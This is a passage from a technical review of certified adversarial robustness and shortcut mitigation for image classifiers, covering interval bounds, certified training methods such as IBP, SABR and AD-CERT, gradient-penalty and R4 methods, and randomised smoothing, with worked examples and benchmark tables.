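The bound is negative, so the input gets no certificate, even though it is robust. Both ReLUs stay active throughout, so the margin is 2x₁ − 1.7, with a minimum of 0.1 at x₁ = 0.9. The intervals are too pessimistic because x₁ − x₂ falls to 0.6 only when x₂ is 0.3, while x₁ + x₂ falls to 1.0 only when x₂ is 0.1. Intervals contain no information about how two values depend on each other, so the calculation combines two minimums that can't occur together.

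In this example, the interval bound at radius r is 0.3 − 4r and the true minimum is 0.3 − 2r. Intervals therefore certify the input up to a radius of 0.075, half the radius of 0.15 at which it stops being robust. At radius 0.05, the interval bound is 0.1, which still certifies the input, although the true minimum is 0.2. In a deep network, this error can build up from layer to layer.

### Wong and Kolter's linear program

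Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train networks on a tighter bound, one that keeps track of some of these dependencies. For an unstable ReLU whose input v lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, they allow any output z that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. They are all linear, so finding the smallest margin they allow is a linear program. The true margins are among those allowed, so a positive minimum proves robustness.

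In the example above no unit is unstable, so the linear program gives the exact minimum of 0.1. For a case with unstable units, consider the margin

3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (0, 0) with radius 1. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2. Intervals allow both outputs to be 2, which gives a bound of −0.5. The linear program limits the outputs to (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Their sum is x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the bound is 0.5 and the input gets a certificate. The true minimum is 1.5. If the constant were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the linear program would also fail on an input that is robust.

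Solving such a program for every training picture and every rival class would take far too long. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using the dual program. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, even if it isn't the best solution. They prove that here the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes a network's gradients, so one such pass gives a valid bound. When no unit is unstable, this bound is the margin at the input minus the radius times the sum of the absolute gradients, or 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 in the first example. Wong and Kolter find l and u for each unit with the same method, one layer at a time.

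A convolutional network trained on MNIST has an error provably below 5.8% when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival method for two-layer networks could guarantee only an error below 35%. AD-CERT has a certified error of 1.47% for changes of the same size.

The bound can also help detect attacks when the true labels are unknown. If the verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same everywhere within the radius of an incoming picture, that picture can't be an altered version of one the network classified differently. Flagging every picture without such a proof catches all successful attacks within the threat model, along with some harmless pictures.

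### Training on the interval bound

In IBP training, the program replaces each margin in the usual loss with its interval lower bound. If mᵢ is the lower bound on the margin over rival class i, the loss on one picture is

log(1 + the sum over i of e^(−mᵢ)).

This loss rises when any margin falls, so it can't be smaller than the true worst-case loss. In the first example, the loss is 0.554 on the unaltered input and 0.644 under the worst permitted change, while the IBP loss is 0.744. Lowering the IBP loss trains the network both to classify the image correctly and to keep its intervals narrow.

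One training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one because the program passes two bounds through the network. The intervals of an untrained network can grow enormously from layer to layer, so training starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. Melis and colleagues spend 80 of 160 passes through the data increasing the radius to 2/255, and 120 of 240 increasing it to 8/255. Like other recent researchers, they also use starting weights and a penalty that Shi and colleagues designed in 2021 to keep the intervals from growing too large.

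A network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) reached 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 in CTBench, a benchmark that trains and tunes many certified training methods in one software library. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 67.49%, about 21 percentage points lower than Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher.

### Why looser bounds often train better

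Training on tighter linear bounds has usually given worse results than training on intervals, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues summarise two explanations from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation, because the loss from a tighter bound can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. This can happen with CROWN, a fast linear method that many verifiers use. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with the line z = 0 or z = v, whichever fits better, where v is the ReLU's input. If v ranges from −1 to 1.01, the better line is z = v, and the lower bound at v = −1 is −1. If the range shifts to −1.01 to 1, the better line is z = 0, and the lower bound jumps to 0. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, so gradient descent can optimise them more easily.

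Mao and colleagues found that IBP training also makes the intervals tighter. In the first example, one neuron could replace the two. The margin ReLU(2x₁) − 1.7 has the same values as the original near the input (1.0, 0.2), but its interval lower bound at radius 0.1 is 0.1, which is the true minimum. For two linear layers W₁ and W₂ with no ReLU between them, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r and the interval radius is |W₂||W₁|r. For the original pair of neurons, the true radius is 0.2 because the two weights on x₂ cancel, but the interval radius is 0.4 because taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation. Avoiding weights that cancel can shrink the interval radius, but it also restricts what the network can compute, which probably explains part of the loss in accuracy on unaltered pictures.

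The advantage of loose bounds may depend on the radius and on careful tuning. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and tighter linear bounds for the output. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods thoroughly at a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified accuracy and IBP reached 55.99%. CROWN-IBP was also 7 points more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, IBP had the higher certified accuracy, 35.35% compared with 34.41% for CROWN-IBP. The best settings at 8/255 also relied almost entirely on intervals by the end of training.

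### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Training on the full interval bound regularises the network more than necessary. In 2023, Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, which computes intervals over only a smaller box within the permitted region. It runs an attack, then places the box around the altered image, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the region.

In the first example, the most harmful change lowers x₁ to 0.9. With a box half the full size, x₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.0 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.25. The interval bound on the margin is then 0, compared with −0.1 for the full box and 0.1 for the attack alone. The relative size of the box therefore controls how close the loss is to that of adversarial training or IBP.

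MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes both losses in full and mixes them:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.694, halfway between 0.644 and 0.744. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss. Both methods use expressive losses, which move continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss, without decreasing, as α rises from 0 to 1. TAPS instead uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

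The best mixture depends strongly on the radius. In AD-CERT, which also mixes an attack term with the IBP loss, Melis and colleagues set the IBP weight α to 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can have an effect because loose bounds can make the IBP loss very large. When they tried eight values of α on TinyImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images and under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once α became too small to keep the network verifiable.

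### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

CC-DIST and AD-CERT, the two most recent methods of this kind, start from an adversarially trained teacher because it is more accurate than any certified network. A student with the same architecture learns from the teacher's outputs, while an interval-bound term in the loss keeps the student verifiable.

In De Palma's CC-DIST, the student learns to match the teacher's features, the values just before the last linear layer. For each feature, CC-DIST mixes the student's value under attack with the lower and upper interval bounds, using the same α as in CC-IBP. The loss includes the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the unaltered image to the farther end of the mixed interval. If the teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's feature under attack is 0.9, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.6, then α = 0.1 gives a mixed interval from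 0.86 to 0.97. The penalty is 0.14², or about 0.02. With α = 1, it is 0.6², or 0.36.

Over six runs at 2/255, CC-DIST averaged 81.59% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP. The gains on TinyImageNet were also clear. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the variation between runs.

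AD-CERT keeps the teacher out of the interval calculation. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the unaltered picture, student on the altered picture) + α · IBP loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Melis and colleagues prove that, for a given altered picture, the first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the term is smallest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log 8, or about 2.1. With ordinary labels, adversarial training always favours a larger difference. The researchers suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

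The student needs to see altered pictures during training. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and trained a student at 2/255 to match the teacher only on unaltered pictures, its accuracy under attack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student trained to match the teacher on altered pictures reached 73.62%.

The two papers report different certified accuracies for CC-DIST at 2/255. Melis and colleagues ran it with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings and got 59.80%, nearly five points below De Palma's published average. AD-CERT reached 65.20%, well above their CC-DIST result but only about half a point above De Palma's. They acknowledge that tuning CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap between the two methods in their runs.

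### Sound certificates from an unsound loss

The IBP loss over the full region is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the losses of SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-DIST and AD-CERT are not. Suppose the attack in the first example mistakenly raised x₁ to 1.1 instead of lowering it. SABR's half-size box would then cover x₁ from 1.0 to 1.1 and give a margin bound of 0.2. The true minimum margin is 0.1, so training would treat the input as safer than it is.

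The certificates are still valid because the verifier computes its own bounds over the whole permitted region after training. A badly chosen loss can result in few images being certifiable, but it can't produce a false certificate.

The value of an unsound loss gives no guarantee, even for the training images, and researchers can't easily use it to choose between versions of a network. Melis and colleagues instead average the weights from several points late in training. Networks trained with such a loss also depend on a slow verifier for their high certified accuracy. For a published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% with fast linear bounds alone and 63.24% with branch and bound. The older IBP network of Shi and colleagues reached 52.85%, so the newer method's advantage appears only with branch and bound.

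Training the AD-CERT student at 2/255 took about 7 hours and verifying it took about 73 hours on part of one GPU. In their own CIFAR-10 study, Kaulen and colleagues reduced the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and found the same best trade-offs. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more certificates.

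### Progress at two radii

The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images before the slash and certified accuracy after it, both in percent. Melis and colleagues compiled the figures, taking the CC-DIST results from De Palma and the other earlier results from CTBench.

| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
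| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 9 points from IBP to AD-CERT, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by nearly 12. Most of this gain came with SABR. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.56 points, or 56 pictures out of 10,000. Repeated runs of a single method can differ by as much. When Melis and colleagues ran MTL-IBP three times at 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.90 points. AD-CERT varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and its average of 35.78% was still the highest of the three methods they repeated.

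A better verifier would hardly help at the larger radius, 8/255. The AD-CERT student is 36.69% accurate under attack, so a better verifier could certify at most 85 more images. The larger loss comes from training, which leaves the student nearly 20 points less accurate than its teacher on unaltered images and wrong on almost half of them. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, partly because SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy.

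### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each entry in the table shows one trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. Researchers can usually change the settings to raise one while lowering the other. If one method has 80% accuracy on unaltered images and 64% certified accuracy, and another has 78% and 65%, their ranking depends on which measure matters more.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other setting of that method can match on both measures and beat on at least one. They searched jointly over the learning rate, the training radius, the strength of the attack, the mixing weights and other settings. They ran three searches for each method and radius, training 100 networks in each search. To save time, they used fast bounds during the search and ran branch and bound on only a selection of the best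 networks.

The table below, in the same format as before, shows the one CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen and colleagues selected from each front to compare with the CTBench results.

| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

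Older methods improved considerably on earlier results, such as the 67.60% and 57.11% that CTBench had reported for CROWN-IBP at 2/255. The gain came partly from keeping some weight on the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, a term later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. At 2/255, SABR gave the best results for high accuracy on unaltered pictures, and MTL-IBP reached slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were modestly better where accuracy on unaltered pictures was high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

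Their study doesn't include AD-CERT or CC-DIST. Melis and colleagues claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on all five of their benchmarks, but they compared it mostly with the CTBench figures. On TinyImageNet, two of the retuned methods have higher certified accuracy. AD-CERT reaches 40.06% accuracy on unaltered images and 28.19% certified accuracy. Retuned SABR is better on both measures, at 40.61% and 28.86%, and retuned MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% and 30.67%. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, AD-CERT and retuned IBP are practically equal, with 93.98% and 94.00% certified accuracy.

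On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy, but its lead over the best retuned network is 0.54 points at 2/255 and 0.49 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as similar performance, because repeated runs vary by about that much. At 2/255, the retuned MTL-IBP network is more accurate than AD-CERT on unaltered images.

This comparison across papers is not controlled. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 networks per method and benchmark, while Melis and colleagues did little tuning, so AD-CERT might improve with the same effort. On the other hand, Kaulen and colleagues used larger training batches, which they had found to reduce performance, and their search may have missed good settings, since for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the ranking by fast bounds agreed only weakly with the ranking after branch and bound. In Melis and colleagues' own trade-off curves,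 AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy, but they varied only the mixing weight, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the best trade-offs depend on several settings at once.

Many of the published figures are probably also too high because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but a smaller share of new images would probably receive one.

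## Bounding the influence of image regions marked as irrelevant

The certificates in the previous section cover only tiny changes to each pixel, so they can't rule out reliance on a shortcut as large as a sandy background. If a person can point to the shortcut in the training images, training can target it directly. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, about half of the images of harmless lesions show a coloured plaster beside the lesion, and a network can learn to treat the plaster as a sign that the lesion is harmless. To prevent this, researchers mark the plaster's pixels and train the network so that its output changes little when those pixels change. The network needs the marks only during training.

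### Penalising the gradient on marked pixels

The older approach comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In simplified form, they minimise

usual loss + λ · sum over marked pixels d of (∂f/∂x_d)²,

where ∂f/∂x_d is the rate at which the network's output f changes with pixel d. The penalty pushes this rate towards zero on the marked pixels. A validation set that contains the same shortcut can't show which λ works best, so they recommend a value that gives the loss and the penalty similar sizes.

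The method was tested on Decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square corresponds to the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching that of the same network on ordinary digits.

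Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, confirmed that the penalty works on such data. In their version, it raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for training without the squares. The squares' importance to the network fell to zero when measured by gradients, but only from 60% to 32% when measured by LIME, which estimates importance from how the output changes when parts of an image are altered.

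### Why a small gradient is not enough

Suppose the marked region is a single number s, which is 0 in every training image of one class and 1 in every image of the other. A network could output

2·ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.75).

This function is 0 up to s = 0.25, rises linearly to 1 at s = 0.75, and stays there. Its slope is zero at both training values, so the gradient penalty is also zero, even though the output depends only on the shortcut.

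A strong penalty on large weights can help, because the output can rise from 0 to 1 over this distance only if its slope is at least 1 somewhere. But the penalty also limits how sharply the network can respond to the pixels that matter.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) analyses this problem for Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function to the training points. A length scale sets how quickly the function can vary. Even if the gradient along a marked coordinate is zero at every training point, the paper's lower bound on the change in output is proportional to the average of 1/(length scale)². Making the change small therefore requires a smoother function overall. The bound leaves constants that depend on the data unspecified, so it doesn't give a usable number for a particular model.

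They also trained a small network on points with two coordinates, one of which was marked as irrelevant. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary ran in the right direction at every training point but curved between those points. It became straight only when they added a strong penalty on the weights.

### Marks as a threat model

Heo and colleagues instead treat the marks as a threat model in which an adversary may change only the marked pixels. Training minimises

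L(θ, x, y) + α · max over δ of L(θ, x + m·δ, y),

where m is 1 on marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and each entry of δ lies between −κ and κ. They approximate the maximum in three ways: by averaging over random noise, by running seven steps of projected gradient descent, and by computing interval bounds with a radius of zero on the unmarked pixels. Only the intervals give an upper bound.

Marking only x₂ as irrelevant tightens the interval bound for the network from the previous section, whose margin is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.7. At the input (1.0, 0.2), the bound for radius r is 0.3 − 2r, compared with 0.3 − 4r when both coordinates may change. It certifies only changes to x₂ of less than 0.15, although no change to x₂ of any size can bring the margin below 0.3.

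A verifier could compute such certificates for new images, but someone would have to mark the irrelevant region in each one. Heo and colleagues report only empirical accuracy.

### The bound on the change in output

Their theoretical bound follows from a short argument about one marked coordinate. Suppose the output changes by at most K per unit of this coordinate. Suppose also that training has brought the output within τ of the target at some of the coordinate's values, and that every other possible value lies within distance C of one of these. The output is then never more than KC + τ from the target, so the outputs at any two values differ by at most

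2KC + 2τ.

For K = 2, C = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.5. If training covers every value, C is zero and the bound no longer depends on K, so the network doesn't have to be smooth.

Heo and colleagues apply this argument to a Gaussian process and leave out τ. They replace K with q·δ_max·f_max, where δ_max is the largest change in the marked coordinate and f_max is the largest output, which gives

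change in output ≤ 2C·q·δ_max·f_max.

The proof of this value for K has a gap. The output is a sum with one term per training example, and the proof bounds the slope by the largest distance times this sum. Terms with opposite signs can cancel in the output without cancelling in the slope, so this bound needs an extra assumption. The theorem also doesn't certify any of the neural networks in the paper's experiments.

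The bound is too weak to be useful when C is large, and covering the possible values becomes much harder with many marked pixels. At a spacing of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one pixel has 11 values to check, but ten pixels have 11¹⁰ combinations, or about 26 billion, far more than an attack can check.

Heo and colleagues give an example of training with random noise in which each of D marked pixels equals the label exactly, and one unmarked feature equals the label plus noise of variance 0.1. If training adds noise of variance 1 to the marked pixels, a linear model puts a share D/(D + 10) of its total weight on them. The share is 9% for one marked pixel, 50% for ten and 99% for a thousand. It grows because the noise averages out over many pixels, so together they still reveal the label.

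An exact worst-case search would avoid this failure. Moving all the marked pixels by κ in the same direction changes the output by κ times their total weight, no matter how many pixels share that weight. But in deep networks, neither attacks nor intervals find the exact worst case.

### Gradient penalties, robust training and their combination

Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half of the image, on either side. In the test images, the decoy indicates a wrong digit. Their plant dataset contains images of healthy and diseased leaves, with the background marked as irrelevant because networks had relied on the nutrient solution around the leaf. For testing, they replaced the background with an average colour.

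The table gives average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it, in percent, averaged over three runs. The groups are the ten digits, the two plant classes, and three kinds of ISIC image: cancer, harmless with a plaster and harmless without one. CDEP is an older method that penalises a different measure of the marked pixels' importance.

| Method | Decoy MNIST, harder version | Plants | ISIC |
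|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.1 / 28.1 | 74.2 / 58.0 | 66.6 / 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Attacks | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Intervals | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
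| Attacks + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

The group DRO result for Decoy MNIST may be a copying error, because the same figures and standard deviations appear in the paper's appendix for one setting of the gradient penalty.

On the decoy images, combining the methods nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy of either one alone. This may be because only the combination made the gradient on the marked half small both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the marked half was only 0.0023, but it was still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had weakened the response to the whole image. With intervals alone, the ratio was 5%, but the gradient on the marked half was 6.7.

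The gains on real photographs were smaller. On plants, adding the gradient penalty to attacks slightly lowered accuracy. On ISIC, attacks with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a plaster from 55.9% to 69.6%. But accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%, which would be a serious problem in a screening tool. Training this way also took seven times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.5 times for intervals with the gradient penalty.

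Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network on about 600 images from Salient ImageNet, where people had marked irrelevant regions. With ordinary training, noise in those regions lowered the network's accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5%. When training used attacks and the gradient penalty, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%.

### R4: keeping the gradient small in a whole region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single penalty. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

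usual loss + λ · max over ξ of ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖,

where ξ ranges over changes of size up to ε. The penalty is the largest gradient on the marked pixels anywhere in a region around the training image. In the example with the number s, the older penalty is zero, but R4 with a radius above 0.25 would find the slope of 2.

If this gradient has length at most δ* throughout the region, changing the marked pixels by a total distance r within it changes the output by at most δ*·r. This Lipschitz bound applies only to the marked pixels and only within the region. Ghitu and colleagues state a weaker bound, δ*·ε·(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes, which is false. For example, the slope of sin(1000s)/1000 never exceeds 1, but it changes at a rate of up to 1000. Their bound still holds because the simpler bound implies it.

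The number of marked pixels also matters. If k pixels each change by 0.1, the total distance is 0.1·√k, which is 0.4 for a square of 16 pixels and 4 for a region of 1,600.

Ghitu and colleagues also argue that robust training controls the marked weights of a linear model less well than R4 does, by a factor that includes √k. The √k is unnecessary, because an exact worst-case perturbation of size ε changes the model's output by at least ε times the length of the marked weight vector.

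Rand-R4 estimates the maximum by sampling, Adv-R4 searches for it with an attack, and Cert-R4 uses intervals for the output and the gradient. Only Cert-R4 can provide a proven δ*. The paper's formulas for Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training image. This change is zero for any linear classifier, even one that uses only the marked pixels, so a bound on the output must also include the gradient at the training image.

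The table uses the same format as before. Decoy MNIST is the version with small squares, and Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to photographs of skin lesions.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 | 70.8 / 52.5 | 82.0 / 51.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 72.5 / 63.0 |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 | 76.5 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 70.9 |
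| Rand-R4 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 71.1 / 69.5 | 67.2 / 66.5 | 87.3 / 78.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 85.7 / 66.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | 82.7 / 82.3 | 85.4 / 71.5 |

Cert-R4 was clearly ahead on the two decoy datasets. On plants, its worst-group accuracy was about 6 points higher than that of intervals combined with the gradient penalty, but Heo and colleagues had reported 80.1% for that combination, which would reduce the lead to about 2 points. On ISIC, the two methods differed by an amount well within Cert-R4's standard deviation of 9.2 points.

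The proven bounds on the gradient varied even more. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.93 on Decoy MNIST and 1.3 on Decoy DERM, but 89 on plants. A gap of 89 allows slopes of at least 44 in size, so changing a pixel by 0.02 could change the output by almost 0.9. The high accuracy on the plant images therefore came without a useful certificate. Cert-R4's accuracy also dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers, and they report no results for it on large pretrained networks.

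Words can also be marked as irrelevant. Ghitu and colleagues added "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" to the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in each test review. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4.

### Incomplete and wrong marks

The gradient penalty can work even when the marks cover only part of the shortcut. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on digits, it raised accuracy by 19.6 points with incomplete marks and 19.9 with correct ones. On pictures of clothing, the gains were 24.2 and 31.1 points. Adding copies of the training images with the marked region altered was much more sensitive to incomplete marks. On digits, it gained 20 points with correct marks but only 6.7 with incomplete ones, because the copies still contained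 part of the shortcut.

They also tried arbitrary marks. CDEP improved accuracy on digits by 17.8 points with these and by 18.2 with correct marks, so its gain there had little to do with where the marks were. Ghitu and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of several methods on Decoy MNIST depended strongly on the penalty on large weights but hardly changed with the share of images that had marks. Cert-R4 needed no weight penalty on this dataset and failed only when there were no marks at all.

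Marks that were too large hurt R4 most, because they suppressed useful pixels. Shifted marks also lowered accuracy, especially when the marked regions were large. Marks that were too small had little effect.

### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts have no separate region to mark. In the coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimisation, the colour lies on the same pixels as the shape. A patient's sex can affect a whole chest X-ray, so labelling each image, as Makar and colleagues' method does, is more suitable than marking a region.

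Images with an easily located shortcut can contain other shortcuts too. Heo and colleagues note that the ISIC images with plasters consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even without the plaster. After penalising reliance on the plasters, Friedrich and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted unmarked dark corners in the photographs. In their ISIC tests, the penalty halved the plasters' importance as measured by gradients, but no method improved accuracy.

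### Changes larger than the trained radius

In the example with the number s, attacks or R4 with a radius of 0.2 would detect nothing, because the output starts to change only at a distance of 0.25 from the training values. The radius also mattered on the harder Decoy MNIST, where training with attacks gave a worst-group accuracy of 13.6% at radius 0.1, 51.4% at radius 3 and 42.6% at radius 5.

To test a large change, Heo and colleagues replaced each plaster in the ISIC images with its average colour. This lowered accuracy on these images from 99.0% to 62.2% for models trained with attacks, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for models trained with intervals. The standard deviations after the change were about 17 points, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

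They also added noise to the backgrounds of the plant images. As the noise level rose from 1 to 30, worst-group accuracy fell from 67.2% to 50.8% for training with both attacks and the gradient penalty, from 66.1% to 34.8% for training with the gradient penalty alone, and from 43.5% to 22.0% for ordinary training.

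## Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Melis and colleagues certify their networks with a branch-and-bound search, which can take exponentially long in the worst case. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks provide certificates without such a search. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and uses the network's most common answer. A Lipschitz network has layers that can't amplify a change, so its scores for an input are enough to calculate how much that input can change without changing the answer.

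Most work on both methods scales pixel values from 0 to 1 and measures a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A change of length 1 can turn one value from 0 to 1, or shift 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

### A vote among noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For each input, g returns the class that f predicts most often when independent normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value.

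Suppose f predicts the top class for noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. The theorem states that g gives the same answer after every change to x shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The other classes can't have a total probability above 1 − p_A, so we can use this value for p_B. For a lower bound p above one half, the radius is then

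R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. It falls to 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 0.13 for p = 0.6.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it assigns the top class to a share p of the original cloud, so we look for the classifier with this share that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If the cloud moves a distance r towards this boundary, the top class keeps the share

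Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which is above one half exactly when r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with p = 0.99, the share is 63% for a change of length 1 and 47% for a change of length 1.2.

Since this worst case is a possible base classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. If f is linear, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a neural network, the true radius may be larger. The theorem holds for any f, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

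### What the certificate covers

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get this class.
3. Compute a lower bound p on the class's true probability that fails with probability at most 0.001.
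4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same class, p is about 0.989, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.145. If all of them agree, p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take at least 218,000 copies, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

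Each certificate is therefore statistical, with a chance of up to 0.1% of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 could include about ten wrong ones. This chance comes only from the sampling. If the bound p is correct, no change shorter than R can alter the answer of g.

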